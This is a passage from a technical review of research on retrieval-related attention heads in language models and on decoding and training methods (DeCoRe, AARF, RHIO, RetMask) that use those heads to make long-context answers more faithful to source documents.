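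In Llama-3.1 8B, CoRe heads averaged 52.1 on BEIR, compared with 51.3 for query-focused heads, 50.2 for all heads together and 50.0 for needle heads. Their biggest advantage over query-focused heads was on Quora, which tests finding duplicate questions, where they scored 82.3 compared with 74.6. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for attending to near-duplicates.

However, their own temperature test casts doubt on this explanation. With $t$ at 0.01 or 0.001, the Quora score fell to 74.5, about the same as for query-focused heads. At such low temperatures, the contrastive score comes close to checking whether the relevant passage gets more attention than every other one, so the penalty remains. Needle heads also scored 80.1 on Quora without any such penalty. The advantage may depend on which few heads happen to be selected.

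CoRe heads are mostly in the middle layers. Tran and colleagues could leave out the last half of a model's layers with almost no loss in ranking quality, which makes sense because ranking passages doesn't require the model to write. The experiments measure only ranking, so they don't show what part the heads play in writing an answer.

### Redirecting attention during the answer

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, score each head by the average share of its attention that goes from the answer tokens to the relevant document. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they count attention to any word in that document. They call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads.

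Each question came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The distraction analysis used questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could answer when it had only the relevant document. The top contextual head gave that document about 29% of its attention when the model also answered correctly with all 20 documents, but 11% when it did not. The head's attention to the most distracting document was about 13% when the model answered correctly and 20% when it did not.

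These errors differ from the needle hallucinations of Wu and colleagues, in which the heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the prompt. Here, the top head gave those tokens slightly less attention when the answer was wrong (9%) than when it was right (11%). The same was true of three of the other four heads in the top five. When the other documents are related to the question, the heads seem to attend to the wrong document rather than none, which is closer to wrong extraction.

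To test whether the attention affects the answer, Zhu and colleagues changed it directly. If a head gave a total share $\pi$ of its attention to the relevant document, they replaced that share with $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaled the rest so that all the attention still added up to one. A share of 20% becomes 85% when $\tau$ is 0.1 and practically zero when $\tau$ is 1,000.

| Condition | Exact answers |
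|---|---|
| 20 documents, normal attention | 59% |
| Attention raised in the top 20 heads | 91.6% |
| Attention lowered in the top 20 heads | 32.0% |
| Only the relevant document | 84.7% |
| Only the 19 irrelevant documents | 27.6% |

Changing attention in 20 of the model's 672 heads had about as much effect as removing the distracting documents or the relevant one. Raising attention in fewer than 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3%, although this control used a weaker setting ($\tau$ at 0.3). The experiment is more informative than ablation because the heads keep working and the effect goes in both directions. However, it still tests short answers that the model can copy, and the experimenter has to specify which text the heads should attend to.

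Without using labels, Zhu and colleagues also trained vectors that shift the heads' attention toward relevant text. The vectors raised accuracy from 59.4% to at most 67.1%. On *HELMET*'s RAG tasks, with 32,000 tokens and 20 heads, a moderate shift lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 63.0 to 60.3 and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 57.7 to 58.5. The researchers left out summarization and the other *HELMET* tasks in which another model judges the output.

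### How much the lists overlap

All three groups compared their heads with the heads that the copying rule selects. The last column gives the number of shared heads expected if both lists were random.

| Lists compared | Model | Heads per list | Shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-focused and copying rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Query-focused and copying rule | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 32 | 4 |
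| Contextual and copying rule | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20 | 5 | 0.6 |
| CoRe and copying rule | Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| CoRe and copying rule | Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 | 0.06 |
| CoRe and query-focused | Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 3 | 0.06 |
| CoRe and query-focused | Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 | 0.06 |

In most of these comparisons, the lists share far more heads than expected by chance, but most of the heads differ. Very short lists can exaggerate the difference, since two scores may rank the same heads near the top but in a different order. The overlap between query-focused heads and heads selected by the copying rule rises from 25% to 50% when the lists grow from 32 to 64 heads.

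Some of the remaining difference is noise. When Zhang and colleagues calculated their score from three separate sets of 128 questions, the resulting lists of 64 heads had between 50 and 57 in common. An overlap of 32 is well below that range, so the two scores pick out partly different heads.

### Questions that share few words with the needle

Natural questions often use different words from the passage that answers them. NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", is a needle test that uses such questions. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must combine the text with its parametric knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden.

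This makes the needle much harder to find. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same lengths.

NoLiMa is less suited to studying paraphrase. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), each needle contains a character's name and one fact about that character. The question asks for the name. The model has to find the needle by its meaning, but it can then repeat the name word for word.

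### Measuring what a head writes

The copying rule fails on NoLiMa because, when the model writes "Yuki", its heads are rarely attending most to "Yuki" in the needle. Gema and colleagues report in their 2026 paper on non-literal retrieval that the highest score of any head fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa. The paper introduces Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which measures what a head contributes to the output as well as where it attends.

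First, take a moment when the model writes a correct answer token $y$. For every position $j$ in the prompt, calculate how much the head adds to the logit of $y$ by reading that position:

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}\, u_y$$

Here $u_y$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $y$. A head that puts only 8% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" can therefore outscore one that puts 30% there, when only the first head writes toward "Yuki".

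Second, compare the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $n$ of the $N$ tokens, the contrast is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \; - \; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to a stretch of text as long as the needle. The third step averages the contrast over all correct answer tokens in the tests the model passed.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The head adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from the needle and 58.3 from the rest of the text. Scaled to 12 tokens, the second figure is 0.23, so the contrast is about 4.5, even though more than 90% of what the head adds to the logit comes from outside the needle. A high score means that the needle contributes more per token than the rest of the text, but it may still contribute only a small part of the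 total.

A head that writes "Yuki" while attending to a landmark may also be doing something close to copying. In the Dresden example, the name comes before the opera house, so an earlier head could have copied it to the opera house's position. A later head could then read it from there, as the aggregate heads described by Bick and colleagues do when they read a dictionary value at a line break. Putting the landmark before the name would help test this, because a position can't contain information from later in the text.

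### Removing the heads that LOCOS finds

Gema and colleagues found heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, then tested the effect of removing those heads on 800 other NoLiMa questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads removed. ROUGE-L here compares the model's reply with the correct name. The attention-only score uses the same contrast as LOCOS but leaves out what the head writes.

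| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None removed | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention-only contrast on NoLiMa | 0.148 |
| Copying rule on needle tests | 0.292 |
| Copying rule on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Random | At least 0.358 |

Both changes to the score matter in this model. With NoLiMa data throughout, replacing the copying rule with the attention contrast lowered the result from 0.337 to 0.148, and including what the head writes lowered it to zero. Across the six models, removing the heads chosen by LOCOS did more damage than removing those chosen by the attention-only score in three models and about the same in two. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the attention-only score's heads did much more damage. After 20 heads were removed, ROUGE-L was 0.118 with the attention-only score and 0.369 with LOCOS.

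The figure of 0.292 is for the strongest existing method in the comparison. The comparison did not include query-focused, CoRe or contextual heads, which would be harder to beat because they also do not require literal matching. The attention-only score is the closest substitute for them, and its results suggest that LOCOS would have a smaller and less consistent lead over them.

The removal method also differs from ordinary mean ablation. Gema and colleagues replace a head's query, the vector that determines which tokens it attends to, with an average one. The head then spreads its attention almost evenly over the text but still produces output. Like the noise that Sun and colleagues added, this can do extra harm if the head's output is large, and LOCOS selects heads whose output strongly promotes the answer.

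They did test a related objection, that removing any heads that push toward the right word must lower the score. Removing the 50 heads with the most negative scores, whose contribution comes mainly from outside the needle, made little difference. They describe these heads' contributions as equally large, but the scores are heavily skewed toward positive values, so the negative heads may have had weaker effects to begin with.

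In other tests, the models could still do simple arithmetic and recall facts from training after the same removals, which suggests that the removals did not cause general damage. Five of the six models did get worse at ordinary needle tests, though less than they did on NoLiMa. The list therefore includes heads for literal retrieval as well as heads that work with meaning.

### Beyond NoLiMa

Removing the 50 heads from Qwen3-8B also lowered its accuracy on MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, where the model must work out where an object is after people have carried it between rooms, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. Removing random heads changed neither result by more than 0.05.

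Results for the other models were less consistent. Removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of model and test. On MuSiQue, where copying can supply many of the answers, removing needle heads did more damage in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, removing needle heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while removing LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. The BABILong text mentions every room many times, and copying a room's name doesn't help a model choose the right one.

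Gema and colleagues caution that LOCOS heads matter as a group. In Qwen3-8B, they restored one head's activity at a time in a prompt with the needle missing or scrambled, and measured how much this brought back the right answer. Only two of the ten heads with the largest effects were among the top ten by LOCOS. In Gemma-3-12B, three were.

Most of the top LOCOS heads in the Qwen3 models are in the last quarter of the layers, whereas CoRe heads and contextual heads are mostly in earlier layers. Middle heads may find the relevant text and later heads turn it into words. But the studies used different models, and a score that measures a head's direct effect on the output favours late layers. The comparison would be fairer if all the scores were calculated in one model.

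### From a planted name to a summary

None of the four studies tested its heads on summaries that people had checked for hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues say their findings may not extend to long-document summarization. LOCOS comes closest to measuring how a head contributes to reworded text, but it requires a planted passage and a known answer.

A summary of the ferry notice could begin with "Sunday", "The" or "Ferries" and still be faithful, so there is no single correct first word on which to score heads. A researcher could score heads on the word the model wrote, but then a head that helped to write the unsupported "September" could get credit too. Contrasting the needle with other text is also a problem when relevant information is spread over a document, because useful contributions from outside the marked passage lower a head's score, as Gema and colleagues acknowledge.

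Human annotations could solve part of this problem. A researcher could mark the source passages that support claims in a summary and use those passages to calculate each head's contribution. The researcher could then test the resulting ranking of heads by removing the top ones while the model writes new summaries, provided that annotators counted omissions as well as unsupported claims.

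## Using the heads to make outputs more faithful

If the heads found with needle tests help keep answers true to their documents, methods that exploit those heads should make answers more faithful. Several groups have built such methods. Some change how a trained model generates text, others train the model further, and most improve some measure of faithfulness. But a gain is evidence about the heads only if the same method works less well with other heads or without using heads at all.

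### Contrasting a model with a damaged copy of itself

*DeCoRe*, the method that Gema and colleagues developed, needs no training. At each step, it calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the normal model and once with the top needle heads masked. If masking makes a word less likely, the heads were presumably helping to retrieve it, so *DeCoRe* raises its probability:

$$p(y) \propto \exp\left[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{base}}(y) - \alpha \log p_{\text{masked}}(y)\right]$$

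The strength of the correction, $\alpha$, is the entropy of the normal model's prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain.

Suppose a model is given the altered passage that names Marie Curie as the discoverer of penicillin, and the next word can only be "Curie" or "Fleming". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | "Curie" | "Fleming" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 40% | 60% |
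| Needle heads masked | 10% | 90% |
| *DeCoRe* | 69% | 31% |

The entropy of a 40–60 split is 0.67 with natural logarithms. "Curie" therefore gets a weight of $0.4^{1.67} / 0.1^{0.67}$, or about 1.02, and "Fleming" gets $0.6^{1.67} / 0.9^{0.67}$, or about 0.46. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the last row. The normal model would have answered "Fleming" from memory, but the contrast changes its answer to "Curie", the one in the passage.

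If masking had left the probabilities at 40% and 60%, the two terms with $\alpha$ would have cancelled and nothing would have changed. The correction also nearly disappears when the model is confident, so the method can do little about confident errors. If the model gives "Fleming" 99%, the entropy is only 0.06, and "Curie" would remain at about 1% even if masking raised "Fleming" to 99.9%.

### Results, and the same contrast without heads

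Context-aware decoding makes a similar contrast, but with the intact model's prediction without the document. The table compares the two methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Normal decoding | *DeCoRe* | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, factKB | 47.61 | 66.10 | 67.16 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 19.90 | 19.45 | 18.82 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.62 | 66.08 | 74.21 |
| NQ-Open, with passage | 69.68 | 70.66 | 69.83 |
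| MemoTrap | 64.40 | 74.87 | – |
| IFEval, prompt accuracy | 70.24 | 68.39 | – |

All of these scores are automatic, and no person judged whether the summaries had become more faithful.

*DeCoRe* greatly improved scores on factKB and NQ-Swap, but context-aware decoding did slightly better on factKB and much better on NQ-Swap. NQ-Swap suits context-aware decoding because, without the passage, the model tends to give the answer it remembers, which is the answer the contrast should suppress. Unlike context-aware decoding, *DeCoRe* also works when there is no document to remove, as in MemoTrap and IFEval.

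The results were similar in three other models. Context-aware decoding scored higher than *DeCoRe* on NQ-Swap in all three. On factKB, the two methods nearly tied in Llama-3-70B, while *DeCoRe* scored slightly higher in a Mistral model and clearly higher in Qwen2-7B (76.9 versus 72.0).

For each test, the *DeCoRe* column shows the result with the number of masked heads that worked best, which was 90 for XSum and MemoTrap and ten for the others. With 90 heads throughout, IFEval would have fallen to 59.9 and NQ-Open to 68.7, both below normal decoding. With ten throughout, factKB would have risen only to 57.5. Someone building an assistant for all of these tasks would have to compromise.

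### Random heads in the contrast

A higher score doesn't show that the needle heads were responsible, because *DeCoRe* favours any word that masking makes less likely, whatever the reason. Masking could stop a head from copying a name, but it could also impair the model's understanding of the request or disrupt later layers. In each case, the masked model might make things up more often, and steering away from its predictions would help.

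Gema and colleagues tested this by masking random heads in the damaged copy. The next table gives the best result for each kind of head, so both benefit from choosing the number of masked heads after seeing the results. That number is in brackets, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Test | Normal decoding | Needle heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, factKB | 47.6 | 66.1 (90) | 60.2 ± 6.5 (70) |
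| MemoTrap | 64.4 | 74.9 (90) | 70.8 ± 1.9 (70) |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 66.1 (10) | 62.2 ± 2.8 (60) |
| MuSiQue, passages, step by step | 69.8 | 74.5 (10) | 70.4 ± 1.5 (30) |

Random heads gave about two-thirds of the gain on XSum and 60% of the gain on MemoTrap. They gave less than a third on NQ-Swap and almost none on MuSiQue. This pattern matches the masking results for the same model.

Gema and colleagues emphasize how much the results of masking random heads vary, and conclude that *DeCoRe* can't rely on masking just any heads. That is reasonable practical advice, but the average also matters for learning what the heads do. On XSum, the average is high enough that retrieval isn't needed to explain most of the improvement.

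Not every weaker model is a useful contrast. Contrasting Llama-3-70B with its own masked copy raised its factKB score from 61.3 to 65.5, but contrasting it with the masked 8B model lowered the score to 59.6. The masked model probably has to make the kind of errors that the main model is close to making.

### Strengthening copying heads directly

Sun and colleagues strengthen the heads in the model that generates the answer, instead of damaging a copy of the model and steering away from it. They call their method AARF, short for "Add Attention Reduce FFN", where FFN stands for feed-forward network.

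AARF first runs the *ReDeEP* detector on each token as the model writes. If the hallucination score is below a threshold, nothing changes. If it is above, AARF multiplies the output of the selected copying heads by a constant $\alpha_2$ greater than 1, and the output of selected late feed-forward networks by a constant $\beta_2$ between 0 and 1. Leaving aside effects on later layers, the logit of a token $y$ becomes

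$$\alpha_2 \sum_{h \in A} a_h(y) + \beta_2 \sum_{l \in F} f_l(y) + r(y)$$

where $a_h(y)$ and $f_l(y)$ are the amounts that each selected head and network adds to the logit, and $r(y)$ is the contribution of everything else.

Suppose the copying heads add 3 to "Curie", the late networks add 4 to "Fleming", and the rest of the model favours neither, so "Fleming" leads by 1. If $\alpha_2$ is 1.5 and $\beta_2$ is 0.5, the contributions become 4.5 and 2, and "Curie" leads by 2.5. But halving the networks' output alone would have put "Curie" ahead, since 3 is more than 2. When a method changes heads and networks together, we can't conclude from an improvement that changing the heads contributed to it.

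The human labels in RAGTruth and Dolly (AC) don't cover new responses, so Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses to requests from these datasets, one from the normal model and one from the model with AARF. They report that AARF reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent". They compared AARF only with the unmodified model, so it is unclear whether strengthening other heads would have worked as well.

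AARF may not suit every kind of hallucination either. Multiplying a head's output strengthens whatever the head copies, so if it copies the wrong range of weeks from the ultrasound passage, AARF makes that error more likely. With baseless additions, the document has no correct text for the heads to copy, so any benefit would have to come from weakening the networks.

### Masking heads during long answers

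Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) masked heads to produce training data in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*. They first tested whether needle heads matter for long answers. They found heads with the copying rule of Wu and colleagues and masked them while Llama-2 chat models answered questions from CLAPNQ. Each question came with one document containing the answer and four others from Wikipedia. MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement, checked every sentence of the answers.

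| Model | No heads masked | 100 needle heads | 100 random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

This is the strongest ablation evidence linking needle heads to faithfulness in answers longer than a few words. The result for the largest model is the most striking, because 100 heads are only about 2% of its total. Masking 100 needle heads lowered its score by 35 points, while masking 100 random heads did no harm.

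The gap is also far wider than the one on XSum. The two comparisons use different models and scores, but the tasks also differ. In CLAPNQ, the model has to find the right document among five and take a specific answer from it, which is closer to a needle test than summarizing a single article is. Long answers to factual questions may therefore depend on the needle heads more than summaries do.

MiniCheck's score doesn't distinguish a fluent answer with invented facts from an incoherent one, since the documents support neither. Huang and colleagues suspect that masking 150 heads reduces coherence, and masking 100 might already reduce it somewhat. Testing the masked models on questions without documents, as Gema and colleagues did with theirs, would help rule out this loss of coherence.

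They also read 50 unfaithful answers that Llama-2-7B had written with its heads intact, and compared the errors with those caused by masking. In both cases, the most common error was an answer that began with information from the documents and continued with something made up, followed by completely invented content. Huang and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that retrieval heads may explain ordinary unfaithfulness. This evidence is weak, because a model that lacks information for any reason is likely to invent some. Repeating the comparison with errors caused by masking random heads would show whether the pattern is specific to needle heads.

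### Training on unfaithful answers

The training method, RHIO, starts by masking 100 needle heads and having the damaged model answer 5,677 questions with documents. These answers serve as the unfaithful examples. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct supplies faithful answers to the same questions. A Llama-2 model then learns to write both kinds, with one marker before faithful answers ($m^+$) and another before unfaithful ones ($m^-$). Training minimizes

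$$-\log p(y^+ \mid m^+, x, c) - \log p(y^- \mid m^-, x, c)$$

averaged over the examples, where $x$ is the question, $c$ the documents, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ the two answers.

The trained model answers new questions with all its heads active. It predicts each token once with each marker, and RHIO contrasts the two predictions as *DeCoRe* does, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2. The prediction made with the unfaithful marker replaces the one from *DeCoRe*'s masked copy.

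To test the method, Huang and colleagues assembled GroundBench, which contains 2,913 questions that need long answers, drawn from five existing datasets. They chose documents that contain enough information to answer each question, so that search failures don't affect the results. The table gives the average faithfulness score, again from MiniCheck.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
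| Training on faithful answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Training on both kinds | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Training on both kinds, with contrast (RHIO) | 82.4 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o scored 82.3 on the same benchmark. Most of RHIO's improvement comes from the unfaithful examples, and the contrast adds another 2 to 3 points. Replacing this contrast with context-aware decoding made the results only slightly worse.

Two annotators also checked 200 answers from four systems and found that the documents fully supported 87.5% of the statements from the 13B version of RHIO, 86.5% of those from GPT-4o, and 76.8% of those from the model trained only on faithful answers. With so few answers per system, RHIO's lead over GPT-4o means little, but its lead of almost 11 points over the model trained only on faithful answers is consistent with the MiniCheck results. Of the methods covered here, RHIO has the best evidence that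 its outputs are more faithful.

The answers may have become less complete in some cases. On questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, RHIO's 13B model covered 42.8% of the claims in human-written answers, compared with 47.7% for the model trained only on faithful answers. The contrast accounts for this loss, since coverage was 48.1% without it. However, when annotators rated completeness from 1 to 5 across all five datasets, they gave RHIO 3.8, the model trained only on faithful answers 3.2, and GPT-4o 4.2.

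Huang and colleagues compared masking with other ways of producing unfaithful examples. Training on faithful answers with names or relations replaced gave only marginal gains, and asking a model to write an unfaithful answer worked less well than masking. Examples also worked better when they came from the model being trained than when they came from the other Llama-2 model.

None of the alternative examples came from masking random heads, which would have been the most informative comparison for judging the role of the copying heads. A model with masked heads writes fluent errors in its own style, which could make them more useful for training than edited answers, whichever heads were masked. In the pilot experiment, masking random heads left most answers faithful, but this shows only that it produces fewer errors, not that those errors are less useful. A fair test would collect equal numbers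 of unfaithful answers from masking copying heads and from masking random ones.

### Training with a random-head control

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, did include this control. Their method, RetMask, has a model answer each request twice, once normally ($y_w$) and once with its needle heads masked ($y_l$). It then trains the model to prefer the normal response by direct preference optimization, which minimizes

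$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls when the normal response's probability rises more, relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, than the damaged response's does.

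Ma and Okazaki evaluated the models on *HELMET*. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 128,000-token inputs. In the last two columns, the rejected responses came from the same model with an equal number of other heads masked, or from a smaller Llama model.

| *HELMET* task | Before training | Needle heads masked | Other heads masked | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 46.4 | 48.7 | 47.2 | 47.5 |
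| Citations | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Ranking passages | 13.7 | 18.2 | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| RAG | 58.6 | 59.7 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Questions on long documents | 42.7 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| Summarization | 27.8 | 33.5 | 34.6 | 33.1 |

The needle heads made a clear difference in ranking passages, where masking other heads lowered the score. They also gave the best citation score. Ma and Okazaki correctly describe the citation gain as 70%, but the score is still far below GPT-4o's in the tests by Yen and colleagues.

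Summarization improved by almost 6 points, more than any other task in the table, but it improved slightly more when other heads were masked instead of needle heads. The same happened when Ma and Okazaki repeated the training with a different set of chat requests (33.8 for needle heads and 34.8 for others). The better summaries therefore seem to come from preference training in general. As on XSum, a method built on needle heads raised summary scores, but the higher scores don't establish that those heads were the reason.

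*HELMET* uses automatic scores for some tasks and a model judge for others, including summarization. Because the judge compares summaries with a reference, a summary can score higher by covering more of the reference, even if it adds just as much unsupported material.

The training requests were short, averaging 64 tokens, so few can have included a long document. Surprisingly, training on such requests helps with inputs of 128,000 tokens. The needle heads may also process the user's instructions, as the drop in IFEval after masking suggests, and the model may learn to use these heads better in general. After training, the heads that Ma and Okazaki had masked in Llama scored 0.051 higher on needle tests on average, while the other heads gained only 0.001.

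The gains were smaller in other models. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.7 to 45.6 at 128,000 tokens, but training against randomly masked heads gave 45.9. At shorter lengths, the random version made the model worse than before training. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct improved from 43.7 to 45.5 at 8,000 tokens, while masking other heads lowered its score to 42.9. Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the copying, as in Llama, because the remaining heads can't make up for the masked ones. The order of the results fits this explanation, but four models are too few to establish it.

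Ma and Okazaki list their reliance on needle tests as a limitation because these tests target copying. They expect that finding heads with real-world data could make the method more effective. Summarization is a good task for checking this. If training on rejected responses generated by masking heads that help with paraphrase improved summaries more than training on those generated by masking random heads, the choice of heads would matter for summaries as well.
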